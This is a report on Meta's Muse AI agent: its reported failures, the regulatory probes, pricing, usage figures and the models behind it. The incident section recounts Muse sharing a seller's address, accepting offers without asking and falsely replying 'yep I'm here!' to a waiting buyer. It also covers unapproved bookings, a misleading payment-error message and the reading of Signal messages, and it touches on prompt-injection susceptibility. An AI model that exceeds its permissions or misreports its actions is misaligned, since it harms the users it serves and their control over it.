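In early November, a member of Meta's AI unit told his colleagues that the stray messages appeared to be hallucinations, produced in response to built-in prompts for Muse to engage users between sessions. This is plausible, because a language model prompted for an update when nothing has happened may write a convincing one anyway. It can invent a balance down to the cent as easily as a round number, so the precision of the figures doesn't show that they were real. The engineer said the inventions tended towards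 "the most uncomfortable topics", such as finances and security, and that other people had received updates on their Bitcoin balances.

That explanation fits the bank balances better than the coffee table or the childcare request, which are not especially uncomfortable topics. A reply delivered to the wrong person would also look like an answer to a question the recipient had never asked. Each user has a separate virtual machine, but the text goes to shared computers that run the language model. A fault there could in principle send one user's text back to someone else. The escape flaws Koebler described were in a different part of the system, but they gave employees a reason to take the possibility seriously.

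Reuters could not establish whether Muse was revealing real data or making it up. Some later coverage was less careful. Ma writes that the messages "were confirmed as hallucinations", but this is Meta's explanation of many of them, not an independent finding. The headline of MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) instead implies that the data was real, by referring to reports that Muse showed users other people's balances.

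If Meta kept the text that the model received just before it wrote the message, it could probably check that text, with the employee's consent, to find out where the balance of $2,722.58 came from. If the balance is in the text, the software supplied it, and Meta can trace whose it was. Otherwise, the model almost certainly invented it. Meta has not published such a check for any of the messages.

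### How Muse read Signal messages

The Signal reminder is easier to explain, because Reuters reproduced Muse's access to Signal messages with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies the effects of AI on society. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse read the messages when asked on an Android phone and an Apple laptop, but that the same requests failed on an iPhone.

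Signal encrypts messages as they travel between phones, but the receiving phone has to decrypt them to display them, often in a notification. Muse had permission to read notifications on the Android phone, so it could read the sister's message there without breaking the encryption. On the laptop, it used screenshots and Apple's accessibility tools for people with disabilities. In both cases, Muse bypassed Meta's connector system and relied on permissions from its initial setup.

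The evidence therefore suggests that the permission was too wide. One of the employee's colleagues found that Muse had access to Android notifications by default. Meta replied that Android users must opt in, and that Mac users must allow accessibility and screen recording and then confirm this in the settings. These accounts conflict, unless the employees' version was set up differently or the colleague had agreed during setup without noticing. Even someone who remembers agreeing to notification access may not realize that it includes private messages from every app that shows them in notifications. Reuters concluded that Meta was interpreting users' permissions broadly, an approach that had brought it criticism and large fines before.

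The testers told Muse to read the messages, whereas the employee had not asked for anything. Their test therefore showed that Muse could access the messages, but not how often it does so unprompted. They also didn't publish how many times they tried or how often they succeeded. That matters less here, because anyone who has given Muse the same permissions on a similar device may be exposed.

Signal responded within days with new protections against AI agents. Reuters' *Signal Restricts Screenshots To Block Gemini, Siri AI From Reading Messages* (2026) reported that Signal called them "incomplete" and asked Apple, Google and Microsoft for better ways to keep agents out. Klosowski's *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the update because it is on by default. He describes a change to Signal's phone apps, so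 it would not by itself stop an agent from reading messages on a Mac. Apple also changed its operating system that week, after the Inc. columnist complained about the messages on his Mac, to give people more control over how agents use data.

### A keyboard, a hotel and an Airbnb

The best-documented failure outside Meta involved Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto who was selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse gave his home address to a buyer. 凤凰网 incorrectly says that Muse gave a user's address to a seller. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian article, gives more detail.

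A buyer called Usman asked whether the keyboard was still available. Muse answered at once, agreed on a price and sent him the address. A few hours later he arrived with his wife and daughter and texted that he was there. Muse replied "yep I'm here!", but nobody came out, and he gave up after 20 minutes. An hour later Muse apologized, saying it had been "tied up". Usman thought he had been talking to Robb throughout, who didn't know anyone was coming.

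Robb says he entered his address as the pickup location but never allowed Muse to share it with buyers. He also says Muse accepted low offers without asking him and that he received no notice of the sale. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that Meta was investigating and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on one it already had. Buyers eventually need a pickup address, so Muse may well have treated his entering it as permission to send it.

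But a wide permission can't explain the false replies, because nothing Robb had entered could have indicated that he was at home. The model wrote what a seller would normally write. This was a worse mistake than sharing the address because it kept a family waiting outside. Muse later wrote "I never asked for consent", but this apparent confession is poor evidence because a model can agree with an accusation without having any record of what happened.

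In another case, a journalist at The Information asked Muse during the week of the launch to book two nights at a Marriott hotel in Santa Monica. Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), an AI-written French summary of the article, reports that Muse displayed an error message that the payment had failed and the card had not been charged, but the payment had gone through. When the journalist sent a screenshot of the charge, Muse produced a confirmation number, but it had made two bookings. The hotel's staff canceled one of them, which saved the journalist another $408 plus taxes and fees.

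This looks like an ordinary software fault, possibly followed by a bad decision. Online shops often deal with payments that succeed just as the connection fails, so the buyer sees an error. A careful person checks their bank account or calls the hotel before trying again. If Muse tried again without checking, that would explain the second booking, but the summary doesn't give the order of events.

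The Airbnb booking is the hardest to explain. Muse is supposed to get approval before it buys anything, so even if it mistook "find me a place" for "book me a place", it should have had to wait. Either the employee had given broader permission than intended, or the approval step failed. The employee's settings and Muse's record of actions would probably show which, but neither is public.

| Incident | Model error | Permission too wide | Software fault |
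|---|---|---|---|
| Bank balances | Likely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Coffee table, childcare and similar messages | Possible | Unlikely | Possible |
| Signal reminder | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely |
| Keyboard sale | Likely, for the false replies | Likely, for the address | Possible, for the missing notices |
| Double hotel booking | Possible | Unlikely | Likely |
| Airbnb booking | Possible | Possible | Possible |

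The table leaves out planted instructions because none of these reports mentions one. Usman's messages were what any buyer might write. The evidence is weaker for the other cases because an attacker would try to hide the instruction, and the user might see only what the agent did. To rule out a planted instruction in the Airbnb booking, someone would have to read the pages and emails Muse had read beforehand.

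Two other reports are difficult to classify. Wilkins (2026) reported in October, in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information*, that anyone could see sensitive chat logs without hacking expertise. A sophisticated attack is therefore unlikely, but either a software fault or a confusing sharing option could have exposed the logs. Pearl (2026) reported, in *Meta’s Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors*, that Meta had tested passing some tasks to a "human concierge" who made phone calls, and that one of these contractors reportedly behaved in a racist way.

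### Investigations and liability

In November, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, opened an investigation of Muse with other states. MadRobot links it to reports that Muse had profiled users and exposed data such as bank balances. The local radio station 96.7 KISS FM reports in *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* that Meta has 30 days to answer a civil investigative demand, an order to hand over information before any lawsuit is filed. The demand doesn't mean that Meta has broken the law, but it could produce the records needed to tell whether a balance was real or invented.

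Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *After a $25 Billion Deception Ruling, Why Trust Meta* that the federal government also needs the capacity to oversee products like Muse. The privacy group EPIC objects in *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* to how much data Meta collects, and Freedom of the Press Foundation warns in *Meta's Muse AI surprises users* that agents may behave unexpectedly once people give them access to data. Some companies are not waiting for regulators. Ma reports that JPMorgan Chase will not let agents access customers' accounts and act for them.

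Who pays for a mistake depends partly on where the user lives. Reuters reported that Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what the agent does. Writing for Politico in *Meta’s UK rollout for its Muse AI agent*, Bambridge (2026) compared the British and American terms and found that Meta would be liable for more of Muse's mistakes in the UK. This weakens Zuckerberg's argument that liability already gives companies a reason to be careful, because if an American user has to pay for an unwanted Airbnb stay, Meta loses some goodwill but doesn't cover the charge.

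### Why the posts don't give a failure rate

The New York Times, as summarized by 凤凰网, wrote in October that Muse had had only a few safety problems, at a time when 1.8 million people were using it each day. But the number of known problems depends on how many people notice a failure and tell a journalist. With so many users, even a very rare mistake could happen several times a day without appearing in the press.

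The employees' posts have the same problem. If 500 employees had each given Muse two tasks a day for the ten weeks before the Reuters article, that would be 70,000 tasks, and 25 posts would mean one reported failure in 2,800 tasks. With 5,000 employees and ten tasks a day, it would be one in 140,000. If people post about only one failure in fifty, the actual failure rates would be fifty times as high. Reuters may also have seen only some of the posts. Employees test unfinished versions, and they complain more readily than customers, who may not know where to complain.

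A few incidents can still show that a kind of failure is possible. If even one of the bank balances belonged to another user, that would prove Meta's separation of accounts had failed. The number of similar messages would then matter mainly for estimating the damage.

To give a failure rate, Meta would have to publish how many searches, emails, purchases and other tasks Muse carried out in a given period, and how many of each kind went wrong. It would also have to say what it counted as a failure and which version of Muse it had tested. The count should come from a random sample, because complaints miss too many failures. For example, Meta could choose 10,000 purchases at random and ask the users whether they had wanted them. If all of them answered and three said no, the best estimate would be 3 unwanted purchases in 10,000, and the true rate would probably lie between 0.6 and 9 in 10,000.

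Such a survey would not require Meta to read anyone's conversations, but it would miss mistakes that users hadn't noticed. Robb, for example, would have reported no problem on the evening when Usman was waiting outside. Reviewers would also have to check the full records of some tasks, with the users' consent. For the suspected mix-ups, Meta would need to trace a sample of the stray messages to their origin and publish how many contained another person's data, even if none did.

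## The $199.99 tier considered, the prices charged and the number of users

Meta charges at most $100 a month for Muse, half the price in the August headlines. The leaked figure may still have been right at the time. Channel Insider reported that Meta was considering several subscription tiers, and that the highest might cost as much as $199.99 a month, with higher usage limits and advanced capabilities. In June, when The Information first reported a price of up to $200, Meta said it had not settled on one, according to Molla in *Meta is supercharging its subscription businesses*. Meta then had three months before the launch to choose a lower price, and it is unclear why it did.

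### What the plans cost and include

At launch, Muse had a free version and two paid plans, which TechRepublic calls Power ($20 a month) and Maximum ($100 a month). Wang told Axios that the free version should be enough for the "vast majority" of users, and that subscriptions from "real power users" would help Meta cover its computing costs.

Subscribers mainly buy a larger allowance of tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. Power comes with 500 million a week and Maximum with 3 billion, according to *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you* (Owen, 2026), which draws on a TechCrunch report. Maximum offers six times the tokens for five times the price. The free version also has limits, but Meta didn't give them in its launch announcement.

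In November Meta added a feature that only subscribers get. *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that Muse can now phone American businesses for them, for example to reserve a table or deal with customer service. Subscribers in Canada don't have it, according to *Meta’s Muse AI Can Now Make Phone Calls for You* (Qureshi, 2026). TechCrunch warned that many businesses hang up on AI callers, so Owen suggests trying a few unimportant calls before paying for a bigger plan.

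Better models are another reason to pay. *Meta Introduces Muse Wonder AI Model To Enable Advanced Agent Tasks* (Faridi, 2026) connected the model that Meta released on 12 October with the company's efforts to earn more from subscriptions. The fixed plans are simpler than the auction for computing power that Zuckerberg described in his August essay, and customers know in advance what they will pay.

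In mid-2026 Meta was already selling subscriptions for its chatbot, with Meta One Plus at $7.99 a month and Meta One Premium at $19.99. Both let people generate more images and videos, and use more of the chatbot's reasoning, than the free service allows. Neither removes the ads from Meta's apps.

A price of $199.99 would have been normal for a top plan. Molla found it in line with the most expensive offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google's AI Ultra plan cost $249.99 when it went on sale in May 2025. OpenAI has since gone much higher, announcing a $500 plan on 29 September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*). But $200 a month is a lot to pay for help with dinner parties and dental appointments, whereas a programmer can earn it back with a good coding agent.

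| Plan | Monthly US price | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Muse, free | $0 | Most everyday tasks, within limits |
| Muse Power | $20 | 500 million tokens a week; phone calls |
| Muse Maximum | $100 | 3 billion tokens a week; phone calls |
| Top Hatch tier, considered only | Up to $199.99 | Higher limits and advanced capabilities |
| Meta One Plus | $7.99 | More use of the Meta AI chatbot |
| Meta One Premium | $19.99 | More use of the chatbot than Plus |
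| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | OpenAI's Dots agents, since 2 December |
| ChatGPT Pro | From $100 | Dots, before they came to Plus |

### Why an agent costs more to run than a chatbot

A chatbot can usually answer a question by running the model once. An agent runs the model at every step of a task, and each time the software has to supply a record of the whole task so far, because the model retains nothing between steps.

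Suppose an errand takes 30 steps. The model starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and notes, and every web page it opens adds 2,000. It reads 12,000 tokens at the second step, 14,000 at the third and 68,000 at the thirtieth. In total it reads about 1.17 million tokens, because it rereads most of them many times.

The investor Tunguz gives the list price of Muse Spark 1.3 as $1.25 per million tokens read and $4.25 per million written. If the model writes 200 tokens at each step, the errand costs about $1.49. A chatbot exchange with a 1,000-token question and a 500-token answer costs about a third of a cent.

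These are the prices for outside developers, and Meta's own costs are probably lower. Meta can also store, or cache, the results of processing text the model has already read, which makes repeated tokens much cheaper. Using its own model helps too. In July, *Meta Sparks A Price War* put the price of text generated by leading rival models at $25 to $50 per million tokens, several times what Meta charged.

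Even so, a Power subscriber who used the full allowance every week would use more than $2,700 worth of tokens a month at list price, if Meta counts tokens the same way for the allowance and the list price. The allowance would cover about 60 errands a day like the one above, and Meta can offer it for $20 mainly because hardly anyone will use it all.

The virtual machine adds to the cost. Chatbot users can share computers, and someone who asks nothing for a week costs almost nothing. But Muse has to keep each user's files and be ready to restart that user's machine. If a million people each filled the 100 gigabytes that XenoSpectrum described, Meta would need 100 million gigabytes of storage. Most people will store far less, and Meta saves money by not running every machine all the time.

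An agent also runs up costs while its user is asleep. Radochia's Muse sends him a selection of news every couple of hours, or about 360 times a month. If it reads 50,000 tokens each time, it reads 18 million a month. At list price, this one standing request would cost $22.50 a month, more than a Power subscription.

Muse could cut the cost by taking fewer steps. If it could deal with a shop through the Personal Agent Protocol in four steps instead of 30, the errand in the example would cost about 7 cents. Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, told analysts in October that she expected agents to eventually stop navigating every site "like a human". She was talking about the market in general, but the change would also save Meta a lot of money.

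### Downloads, accounts and daily users

By 7 October, a month after the launch, people had downloaded the Muse app more than 6.6 million times and 1.8 million were using it each day, according to Sensor Tower figures that 凤凰网 took from the New York Times. On 21 October, Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent and that a quarter of them used it daily, which would be about 2.5 million. Osmonbekov (2026) reported the call for Fortune in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*.

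Muse may have gained more or fewer than 3.4 million users in those two weeks, because people can talk to it on the web or in WhatsApp without downloading the app, and some who download it never finish setting it up. The two sources roughly agree on the share of regular users, since 1.8 million is 27% of 6.6 million.

The word "used" in Fortune's headline is also slightly too strong. Veiga (2026) wrote in the Associated Press report *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* that 10 million people "have set up accounts", which includes anyone who stopped using Muse after one evening. Daily use is harder to define. If Muse sends someone a list of old computers every morning and they only glance at the notification, Meta may or may not count that as use.

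Zuckerberg also compared Muse with Threads, the social network Meta launched in 2023. Osmonbekov quotes him as saying that "this is more than twice the level that Threads started at". Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news site, reports that he was comparing retention, the share of people who keep using a product. Osmonbekov places the quote directly after the figure of 10 million, but Zuckerberg can't have meant sign-ups, because Threads had 100 million within five days. Higher retention is a better sign for Muse than a large number of accounts.

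Meta has not published the number of subscribers. If one in fifty of the 10 million paid $20 a month, Muse would have 200,000 subscribers and take in $48 million a year from them.

### Subscriptions compared with Meta's spending

One million subscribers would bring in $240 million a year at $20 a month, $1.2 billion at $100, and about $2.4 billion at the $199.99 that Meta considered. That revenue would have to cover the cost of running the agent and any app-store commissions.

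Meta expects its capital spending, mostly on data centers and their equipment, to reach $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. The three sums are about 0.2%, 0.8% and 1.7% of $145 billion. Meta would need about 600 million subscribers paying $20 a month to bring in that much in a year.

This comparison is a little unfair to Muse, because the equipment lasts several years and Meta also uses it for its other products, including the advertising that brought in $63.1 billion in the third quarter. Subscriptions only have to cover Muse's share of the costs. But subscription revenue would have to grow enormously to matter to Meta as a whole, which earns $240 million from ads in a little over eight hours.

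Meta can afford to wait for a while. It made a profit of $9.86 billion in the third quarter, even after a $9.89 billion charge for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health. But its free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion because it had nearly $35 billion of capital spending.

### A fee on what Muse buys

Muse carries no advertising, so Meta wants to earn money from shopping. Zuckerberg said in October that Meta planned to charge businesses a fee when Muse helped them complete a sale. According to Wallstreetcn, more than a quarter of users shop with the agent, and they spend over $200 per purchase on average.

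Meta has not said how large the fee will be. If 2.5 million people each made one $200 purchase a month, they would spend $6 billion a year. A 4% fee on that spending would bring in $240 million, as much as a million Power subscribers would.

Meta probably couldn't collect a fee on every sale, though. It would need contracts with the businesses, including those that Muse now pays with single-use cards from Link, and some will refuse. Li acknowledged that adoption "will likely be uneven" because businesses are wary of giving up their relationships with customers.

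Zuckerberg said Meta earns several hundred dollars a year from each American who uses its apps and that he expects Muse to earn even more. To earn $300 from a 4% fee, Muse would have to buy $7,500 of goods a year for the average user, or about three $200 purchases a month. A Power subscription brings in only $240 a year. For his forecast to come true, people would have to let Muse do a large part of their household shopping, or businesses would have to accept a much higher fee.

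The fee also gives Meta a reason to prefer some shops. Suppose one shop sells a suitable lamp for $54 and pays Meta nothing, while another sells it for $58 and pays a fee. Meta earns more from the second lamp even though the user wants the first. Osmonbekov points out that Muse could give Meta more influence over which sellers people discover. Meta should at least tell users which sellers pay, though the fee doesn't prove that it will use this influence against them.

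Users' data may also be worth money to Meta. Developers who let Meta train on their data pay only 10 cents per million tokens read and 20 cents per million written, a discount of more than 90%. Tunguz treats the discount as the market price of such data. That may overstate the data's value, because Meta could also be using the discount to win customers. But if he is even partly right, the conversations of free users who haven't opted out of training offset some of the cost of serving them.

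### Canada, Britain and the European Union

Zuckerberg's figure of 10 million dates from before Muse launched in Europe. *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November in the app, on the web and in WhatsApp, with support for local retailers and travel services.

Muse launched in the EU on 7 December and, as in the United States, is free for most purposes. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) suggested using the agent to book a ski weekend in the French Alps or find handmade gifts in Berlin. Schock (2026) notes in *Meta Muse* that the European Commission had confirmed in late November that Meta had announced the launch, but had not approved the launch itself, so it doesn't show that European regulators are satisfied with Muse.

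Schock also writes that Muse can build small tools called Spaces, such as trackers and dashboards. These sound much like the dashboard in the prototype, so Meta seems to have kept the idea in some form.

People in India were still on a waiting list in October. Free Press Journal's *Meta Muse India Pricing Tipped* reported prices of 1,799 and 8,999 rupees a month, close to the American prices, but Meta had not confirmed them. If the report is correct, Meta isn't planning a large discount for a country where incomes are far lower, and most Indian users will probably stay on the free version. Each free user will add to Meta's computing costs, and a Wallstreetcn headline already calls computing power Muse's biggest bottleneck.

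### OpenAI's Dots and other rivals

Dots, Muse's closest large rival, has become much cheaper since OpenAI introduced it on 29 September. At first, personal use required ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month. On 2 December OpenAI added Dots to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month, according to *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026). OpenAI cited improved efficiency, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026).

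A Dot does much the same work as Muse. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, it notices that a television its user bought a few weeks earlier now costs $300 less, checks whether the shop matches prices, and requests a refund once the user approves. A $300 refund would cover more than a year of ChatGPT Plus. Subscribers in the United States can also approve purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, and OpenAI plans to give each Dot its own email address, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*.

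Meta still has the advantage of a free version, but OpenAI has the wider reach because Dots are available worldwide, including in Britain and the EU. People who already pay for ChatGPT Plus get a Dot at no extra cost, so they have little reason to pay Meta another $20 for Muse.

Phone calls won't set Muse apart for long either. Google's Gemini already calls businesses for owners of some Pixel phones, and Grok Bot can call people who have agreed to it. Instinct, the startup that worried Zuckerberg in August, has far less computing power than any of these companies, so it will have trouble matching their prices if they keep lowering them.

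### Whether the demand will last

The best evidence for lasting demand is that people trust Muse with their money. In the first week they spent so much through it that Meta had to ask Stripe to raise credit limits. Plaid, which connects apps to people's bank accounts, said it had never seen such an active connector, according to Wallstreetcn. Judging by the retention figure, many people also seem to have found a use for the agent after trying it.

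But Zuckerberg gave that figure six weeks after the launch, when every user was still new to Muse. Meta was also spending millions of dollars on billboards and television ads for Muse, so some of the interest may fade when the campaign ends. In September, Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) noted that agents were popular with programmers but had not yet caught on widely. Two weeks later, Newton (2026) asked in *Muse is having a moment* whether consumer agents were the future or "a mirage".

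Three quarters of the people who set up Muse don't use it every day. This is less worrying than it looks, because an agent that booked holidays and sold cars well would be worth keeping, even though few people do either more than once or twice a year. Monthly use is a fairer test for such errands. Infrequent use matters more for subscriptions, because someone with two big errands a year can pay for two months and then cancel.

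High retention could also partly reflect the trouble of setting up another agent. Users who stay for that reason would pay Meta the same $20, but they might leave quickly if a competitor made switching easy.

By March 2027 the first users will have had Muse for six months. If Meta then reported how many of them still gave it at least one task a month, and how many subscribers had renewed after the first few months, it would be much easier to tell whether people had made a habit of using Muse or had only tried it because of the advertising.

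## Watermelon and the models behind the agent

Meta released Watermelon on 12 October 2026 under the name Muse Wonder. The Information had reported in August that the company was aiming for October, so this part of the leak was accurate. In August it was still unclear whether Watermelon would belong to the Muse family. Fried (2026) linked the two names in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, an Axios report published on the day of the release.

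There are two versions. Developers can use Muse Wonder in their own software or in Muse Code, Meta's agent for programmers. The more capable Muse Wonder Full is only for Muse Code subscribers.

The agent did not switch models that day. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) said that Wonder would "soon power experiences" in Muse, starting with subscribers, but gave no date. It is unclear whether any subscriber had it by early December, and most people were presumably still using Muse Spark.

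Cost is a likely reason to start with subscribers. Developers pay $4 per million tokens Wonder reads (Chen, 2026, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*), compared with $1.25 for Muse Spark 1.3. The 30-step errand that costs $1.49 with Spark at list price would cost $4.68 with Wonder for reading alone.

For everyone else, Meta plans to use Wonder to develop specialized models. Companies often do this by having a large model produce many worked examples and training a smaller one on them. Meta had a small model called Muse Ember out by 9 November, but it is unclear whether it was trained this way or will ever run the agent. The same errand would cost about 12 cents with Ember. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), from a company that tests AI models, found that Ember did as well as Wonder on a test of tasks in business software, scoring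 68.1%. If that holds for household errands, Ember may serve free users about as well as Wonder would.

### The comparison with GPT-5.5

Three months before Watermelon's release, Alexandr Wang said the model had caught up with GPT-5.5, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. Sunil (2026) reported the claim on 3 July in *Meta AI chief says ‘Watermelon’ model has caught up to GPT-5.5*. Nobody outside Meta could test Watermelon at the time, so the comparison must have been based on Meta's own tests, which the company had not published.

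Outsiders can learn very little from such a comparison, even if it is honest. A model that equals a rival at mathematics may be much worse at running errands, and without the list of tests nobody can tell which tasks Wang meant. Results also depend on the settings, because many models can reason for a longer or shorter time before they act. According to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), the model scored 47% on a test of banking tasks at one setting and 52% at a higher one. A company could make its own model look better by running it at the highest setting and the rival at a lower one.

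Watermelon was also unfinished. Around July, Maher Saba, a Meta vice president, asked engineers across the company to write at least one code change a week with Meta's in-house coding agent and to submit corrections when the model made a mistake. The Information, which saw his memo, reported that Meta would use the corrections in the later stages of Watermelon's training. The model Wang was talking about therefore probably differed slightly from the one Meta released.

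Internal tests are more useful to Meta than to outsiders, because Meta can repeat the same tests every month to see whether training is working. Even a published comparison can mislead outsiders if the company chooses a convenient rival. When Meta introduced Muse Code in August, it compared Muse Code's scores with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and critics accused it of obscuring the comparison with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *Meta releases first coding agent, reports first agentic hack*.

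Matching GPT-5.5 in October would have been a disappointing result for Watermelon. A week after Sunil's article, OpenAI already had GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 59 on Artificial Analysis' overall index, four points more than GPT-5.5. By early August, Meta's existing Muse Spark was only one point behind GPT-5.5.

### Why Hatch first ran on Claude

In May, Hatch was running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Clauday's *Meta's consumer agent is currently powered by Claude* attributes this to The Information and adds that Meta planned to switch to Muse Spark once that model was capable enough. longform.social also describes Claude as transitional. Both accounts are second-hand, but they agree.

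When work on the prototype began in February, Meta had no suitable model of its own. Its newest release was Llama 4, from April 2025. *Muse Spark* (2026), a review of the first Muse Spark by the testing company Artificial Analysis, notes that the two versions of Llama 4 had scored 18 and 13 on the company's index. Muse Spark scored 52 when it came out on 8 April, behind only three other models, but its work as an agent did not stand out. On GDPval-AA, a test of realistic office tasks, it had an Elo rating of 1,427, compared with 1,648 for Sonnet 4.6. On the usual Elo scale, that gap of 221 points means that judges should prefer Sonnet's work about 78% of the time.

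A strong model also makes it easier to find faults in the rest of the agent. If an agent books the wrong hotel, the model may have misread the page, or the software may have given it last week's dates. Using Claude, the team could work on approval prompts and memory while colleagues improved Muse Spark, rather than spend much of its time on a weak model's mistakes, which the next model might not make.

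That arrangement makes less sense for a product with millions of users. Meta would be paying a competitor for every step the agent took, and the competitor could raise its prices or end the contract. Meta would also have to explain to users why their email was going to another company's model.

### What can go wrong when the model changes

Replacing the model is risky because the software around it contains many instructions that its builders have adjusted to one model's behavior. Sheasha writes that Meta prepared detailed instructions for each connector and revised them repeatedly. If one of them told the agent to ask the user before doing anything important, one model might ask before buying a $54 lamp. Another might ask only about flights and buy the lamp without the user's approval, unless a separate program stopped the purchase.

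The commands can also go wrong. If the old model always wrote dates as 2026-04-03 and the new one sometimes writes 3/4, a calendar may reject the command or put an April dental appointment in March. Models also differ in how much text they can take in at once. The first Muse Spark had a limit of 262,000 tokens, which Meta raised to a million in July. With the lower limit, the software has to shorten the record of a long errand sooner, and it may leave out something the user said at the start.

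A new model also needs new security tests, since it may be vulnerable to a prompt injection that the old one resisted. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* acknowledged that the first version was susceptible to such attacks when working as an agent, as were many similar models. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers tests of its successor for the same weakness.

Meta prepared its model for Muse by training it to use tools it had not seen before, follow instructions through long tasks and coordinate several agents at once. Meta has not said when the agent moved from Claude to Muse Spark, so some of the failures in staff tests, such as the changed password, may have happened with Claude. A better version of Muse Spark would therefore not be evidence that Meta had fixed them.

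### Muse Spark from April to September

The original Muse Spark, code-named Avocado, was Meta's first model since it hired Wang. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, called it a bellwether for Zuckerberg's spending on AI. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that the model led some health and image tests but fell short in coding and agentic work, the two abilities Hatch most needed.

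Meta concentrated on those areas next. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* described the July version as built for agentic tasks, with major gains in using tools and computers. Weiss's *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (2026) reported Meta's claim that the model surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A day later, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) placed the model level with OpenAI's older GPT-5.4 and nine points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5. Meta's claim could still be true of particular tests or older rivals.

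Two more versions followed, on 5 August and 2 September. The table gives their scores on Artificial Analysis' index, which combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The words in brackets are reasoning settings, and "max" is the highest.

| Model | April | July to 5 August | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 52 | 43 | | |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | | 51 | 53 | |
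| Muse Spark 1.2 | | 54 | 57 | |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (xhigh) | | | 61 | |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | | | 62 | 37 |
| Muse Wonder (max) | | | | 44 |
| Muse Ember (max) | | | | 36 |
| GPT-5.5 | | 55 | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 59 | 61 | |
| Claude Opus 5 | | 61 | 63 | |

Only scores in the same column are comparable, because Artificial Analysis kept changing the index. The same Muse Spark 1.3 model that scored 62 in September scores 37 now that Artificial Analysis has replaced many of the tests, according to *Muse Spark 1.3*, its current page on the model. A smaller revision in August had raised Muse Spark 1.2's score by 2.7 points overnight, more than any other model's, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported.

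Within each column, the gap between Meta and the leader narrowed. Muse Spark was nine points behind in July and five behind in September, when the version on general release tied with GPT-5.6 Sol. That version was also cheaper, at $0.55 per test task against Sol's $0.95. The max version did slightly better, but only Meta's partners could use it at first. Meta has not said which setting the agent uses, but it has a reason to choose a low one because the service is free.

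The tests of agentic work are more relevant to Muse than the overall score. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) reports that the model rose 260 points on the office-work test, to fifth place among all the models tested. But Anthropic had also improved quickly, and Muse Spark 1.2 was still 221 points behind Claude Opus 5, the same gap as between the first Muse Spark and Sonnet 4.6 on an older version of the test.

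Muse Spark 1.3 made its biggest advance on the banking test, which comes from Sierra, Meta's partner in the Personal Agent Protocol. It scored 52% at the max setting, the highest of any model, but still failed almost half the tasks. The test is hard on purpose, so this doesn't mean Muse fails half its errands, but it is a reason to check the result when an errand involves money.

Muse Spark 1.1 scored 69 on a separate index of coding agents in July, behind GPT-5.5 at 76 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 80, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Version 1.3 later reached 85% on a test of work in a terminal, up from 80% for version 1.2. Coding ability matters even to people who never program, because Muse writes code when it builds a tracker or connects to a service that Meta has no connector for.

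### How Wonder compares with its rivals

Wang called the Wonder models "true frontier models, competitive with the best models in the world". That claim is easier to defend for Wonder Full, which scored 56 on Artificial Analysis' index, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Chen reports that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 53. Meta has promised Muse users the ordinary Wonder, not Wonder Full. The ordinary Wonder scored 44 in November, a clear improvement of seven points over Spark and equal to the median for models in the price range of Muse Spark 1.3.

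Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index on 28 October, 16 days after Wonder's release, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second when it appeared on 17 November.

Meta tested Muse Spark 1.3 and Wonder Full at several reasoning settings, on tasks similar to those in the later stages of their training and on others that the training had not targeted. It reports that Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than its scores on the familiar ones would predict, based on how Spark's scores on the two were related. Meta attributes this to Wonder's larger and stronger base model, which it says helps more of what Wonder learns in training carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

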